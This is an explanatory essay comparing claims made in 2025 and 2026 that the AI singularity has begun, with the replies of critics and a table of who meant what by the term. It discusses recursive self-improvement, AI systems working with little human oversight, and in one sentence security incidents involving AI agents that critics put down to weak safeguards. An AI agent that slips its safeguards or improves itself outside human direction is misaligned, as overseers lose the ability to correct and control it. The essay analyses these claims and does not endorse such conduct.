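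Tests that a machine can fail are more useful. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, drew up ten tasks with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. They include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, drafting legal briefs without inventing cases, and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. Another test, ARC-AGI, requires machines to teach themselves new skills from visual puzzles. In July 2026, Live Science reported a best machine score of 30.2%, while people generally get close to 100%. However, both test general ability, so a machine could pass them without improving itself, or improve itself for some time before passing.

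### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. His essay combines several meanings of "singularity". The event horizon corresponds to Vinge's prediction horizon, but Altman predicted the 2030s in some detail, saying that people would still love their families and swim in lakes. He described AI that helps people build better AI as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but said this was not the same as a system rewriting its own code by itself. He also called progress "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. That is accelerating change, and as Kelly had pointed out, such a curve gives no reason to place the takeoff in 2025 rather than any other year.

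Some of the essay's predictions could be checked. Altman expected that systems able to produce new insights would arrive in 2026, and that year they did so in mathematics. He also thought robots able to do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027.

A year later he dropped the qualifications. On a podcast published on 25 July 2026, he said "We're now, like, in the singularity" (TechCentral, 2026). Elon Musk had posted much the same words three days earlier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more careful. Harsh Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that he said in May that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity" and described the current progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said in March that AGI had in effect arrived, but The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he later dismissed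 talk of the singularity as "made up". These two views are consistent, since a machine with human-level ability need not set off runaway progress.

Others had economic or scientific change in mind. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) describes an August letter in which Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. The company's evidence was a surge in new businesses. Sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% in a year, and the median new customer earned 50% more than the previous year's had at the same stage. The figures are striking, but they come from one company whose customers are mostly online businesses, the kind that AI helps first. In July the Stanford tracker showed no decisive evidence of a transformation in the US economy as a whole.

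The most carefully argued declaration came from Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, in *Import AI 477*. He told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting in Bangkok that "The singularity is here". He defined the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so drastically that people find it hard to keep up. His evidence was that AI systems had solved old mathematical problems, designed viruses and drug candidates, and begun to operate laboratory equipment.

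Clark quoted Vinge in support, but the sentence he quoted is about progress driven by greater-than-human intelligence, which Clark's definition doesn't require. Vinge had rejected the same broad use of the word when he found it in Ulam's obituary of von Neumann. Clark said people should expect science as a whole to speed up "in the coming years". So he had good evidence that AI could contribute to science, but the general acceleration he had defined as the singularity was still a forecast.

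### The replies

Stuart Russell said that the singularity had not arrived and that Altman did not think it had either. He pointed out that Altman expected AI to be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Yampolskiy replied that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". Neither denied that AI was advancing quickly, and both had warned for years about what it might become.

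The philosopher Nick Bostrom was less definite. He compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, where a traveller glides over the event horizon and everything still seems the same. The comparison shows how people might cross an important threshold without feeling it, but they might still be able to detect it, since a traveller who knew the mass of the black hole and his distance from it could work out when he crossed. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge from their work. The Week quotes his description of them as a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

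Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined what they meant. He tried several definitions and found that AI met none of them. It could not do everything an expert can, there was no age of abundance, and people could still switch the systems off. He doubted that later generations would ever call a single moment the singularity, and he did not expect such a moment this decade. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, conceded to Live Science that AI was slowly coming to make most of the improvements in AI, but he thought that using tools to make better tools was as old as flint. He is right about that, but a tool that needs nobody to use it would be new.

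Some of those who said the singularity had begun also cited recent security incidents involving AI agents, which critics put down to poor safeguards.

### One test and two verdicts

TechCentral put the question to two South African experts, Steven Boykey Sidley, a technology investor and writer, and Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand. Both used recursive self-improvement as the test. Neither thought it was enough for a machine to pass for a person in conversation or produce remarkable science.

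Sidley said the singularity had started, because Claude would design and write the next version of Claude, with human oversight "only at the edges". Rosman thought it would be an important step if AI began to materially speed up the creation of better AI, but he would not confidently say that the singularity had already begun.

Sidley and Rosman disagree about whether the singularity has begun and about what would count as its beginning. On the first question, Sidley's main evidence was something he expected to happen, and as TechCentral noted, writing most of a product's code is not the same as designing a successor. On the second, METR later found that AI had helped to double Anthropic's pace of progress. That probably meets Rosman's condition for an important step, but it doesn't meet Sidley's description, because human researchers remained in control.

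Rosman also said that people were unlikely to recognize a clear threshold when it arrived, since only the companies would have much of the evidence at first. This is a more practical reason for missing the start than any in Kelly or Hutter, because outside inspectors can reduce secrecy.

### November 2026

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced on 20 November, prompted more declarations. Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* quotes Musk as writing two days later, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". He was replying to a joke about the proof, and El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he neither identified a model nor offered specific evidence.

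Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered the same day. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes him as calling it "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" that could not yet drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours. Other users objected that the 17-year-old has 17 years of experience, and that driverless taxis already carry passengers. LeCun's examples show that AI still lacks some ordinary human abilities. But Vinge's rule concerns intellectual and creative ability, and it is doubtful that driving counts as either, so Marcus's screenplay is a better test of Musk's claim.

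Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, reacted to the same proof by saying that superintelligence was near. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Lauren Giella, 2026) describes his post, in which he said that what people did over the next year would have great consequences. His main argument, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), is that AI should soon be able to automate AI research because it demands much less intellect than the Riemann hypothesis did. This assumes that what is harder for people is also harder for machines. That assumption is unsafe, because AI reached research mathematics before it had a six-year-old's dexterity, although AI research is closer to mathematics than physical tasks are. John Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, also reports on experts who thought that superintelligent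 AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

Two more declarations followed at the end of the month. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) said that there was no "post-human Singularity" yet, because people still chose the problems, supplied the first strategies and interpreted the answers, but that "the threshold has clearly been crossed". It is unclear which threshold it meant, since the article had just described people doing work that machines would do in a singularity.

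Stefan Bauschard's *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (2026) was clearer. He argued from a pattern of results, so his case would survive if some of them failed. He wrote that AI was producing new knowledge and that some of that knowledge was going into better AI. The first claim is well supported. One of his examples for the second is an October result on multiplying matrices, the large tables of numbers on which neural networks run. The number of steps needed to multiply two tables with *n* rows and columns grows roughly as *n* raised to some power, and OpenAI's proof lowered the best known power from about 2.37 to 2.25. This is a great advance in theory, but it doesn't show that AI's discoveries are improving AI, because earlier records of this kind came from methods that are faster only for tables far larger than any computer handles, and chips don't use them.

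Bauschard also passed on a better argument from Yudkowsky, who had noted that for decades the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. A sign chosen beforehand is much stronger evidence than one picked out afterward, because it could have failed to appear. The proof was a sign of capability, however, and a mathematician had worked on it with Claude.

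### How much of the dispute remains?

| Speaker | Verdict | Meaning in use |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2025 | The takeoff has started | Accelerating change, with an early form of recursive self-improvement |
| Altman, July 2026 | It is here | Not stated |
| Musk, November 2026 | It is here | Superintelligence, judged by mathematics |
| Hassabis | In the foothills | A larger change still to come |
| Patrick and John Collison | It began on 1 January 2026 | Economic singularity, judged by new businesses |
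| Clark | It began in 2026 | AI speeding up science faster than people can follow |
| Sidley | It has started | Recursive self-improvement |
| Rosman | Not confidently | Recursive self-improvement |
| Russell | No | AI doing most of the work of improving AI |
| Yampolskiy | No | Something beyond rapid progress; in his earlier work, recursive self-improvement |
| Bostrom | First stirrings only | Recursive self-improvement, with continual learning |
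| Marcus | No | Ability beyond any expert's, or growth beyond human control |
| LeCun | No | Superintelligence, including physical skills |
| Wang | Soon | Superintelligence and unlimited self-improvement |

Most of the disagreement about the present comes from people using the same words with different meanings. Altman in 2025 and Bostrom a year later described nearly the same situation, but Altman called it a takeoff and Bostrom called it first stirrings. If the singularity means a system that improves itself without human direction, hardly anyone in the table thought it had arrived. Clark is right if it means only that AI has begun to speed up parts of science, and Yampolskiy could accept the same facts without calling them a singularity. Musk is right if surpassing people in mathematics is enough for superintelligence, but wrong by Vinge's rule.

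The remaining disagreement is mainly about the future. Wang thought the next year might be decisive, Altman looked to 2028 for the automation of a large share of research, and Marcus expected nothing of the kind this decade. Unlike the declarations, these forecasts will be easy to check.

The dispute of 2013 and 2014 was much like the one in 2026. Starner supported his claim with a prediction, much as Clark and Sidley later did, and his critic answered with a different definition. Starner was also promoting a product, and most of the people who made the 2026 declarations run companies that sell AI or depend on it. Some of the same people took part in both disputes. Musk was already warning about the speed of AI in 2014, and Russell thought then, as he does now, that an explosion is possible but has not happened.

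The evidence is far stronger now than it was in 2014. Machines now do some AI research, which appears on neither Davison's list of signs nor Shalizi's. But the evidence is also harder to inspect, because the best of it concerns unreleased models and is redacted before publication. An outsider who looked for a runaway today and found nothing would have less reason to trust that result than an outsider in 2014.
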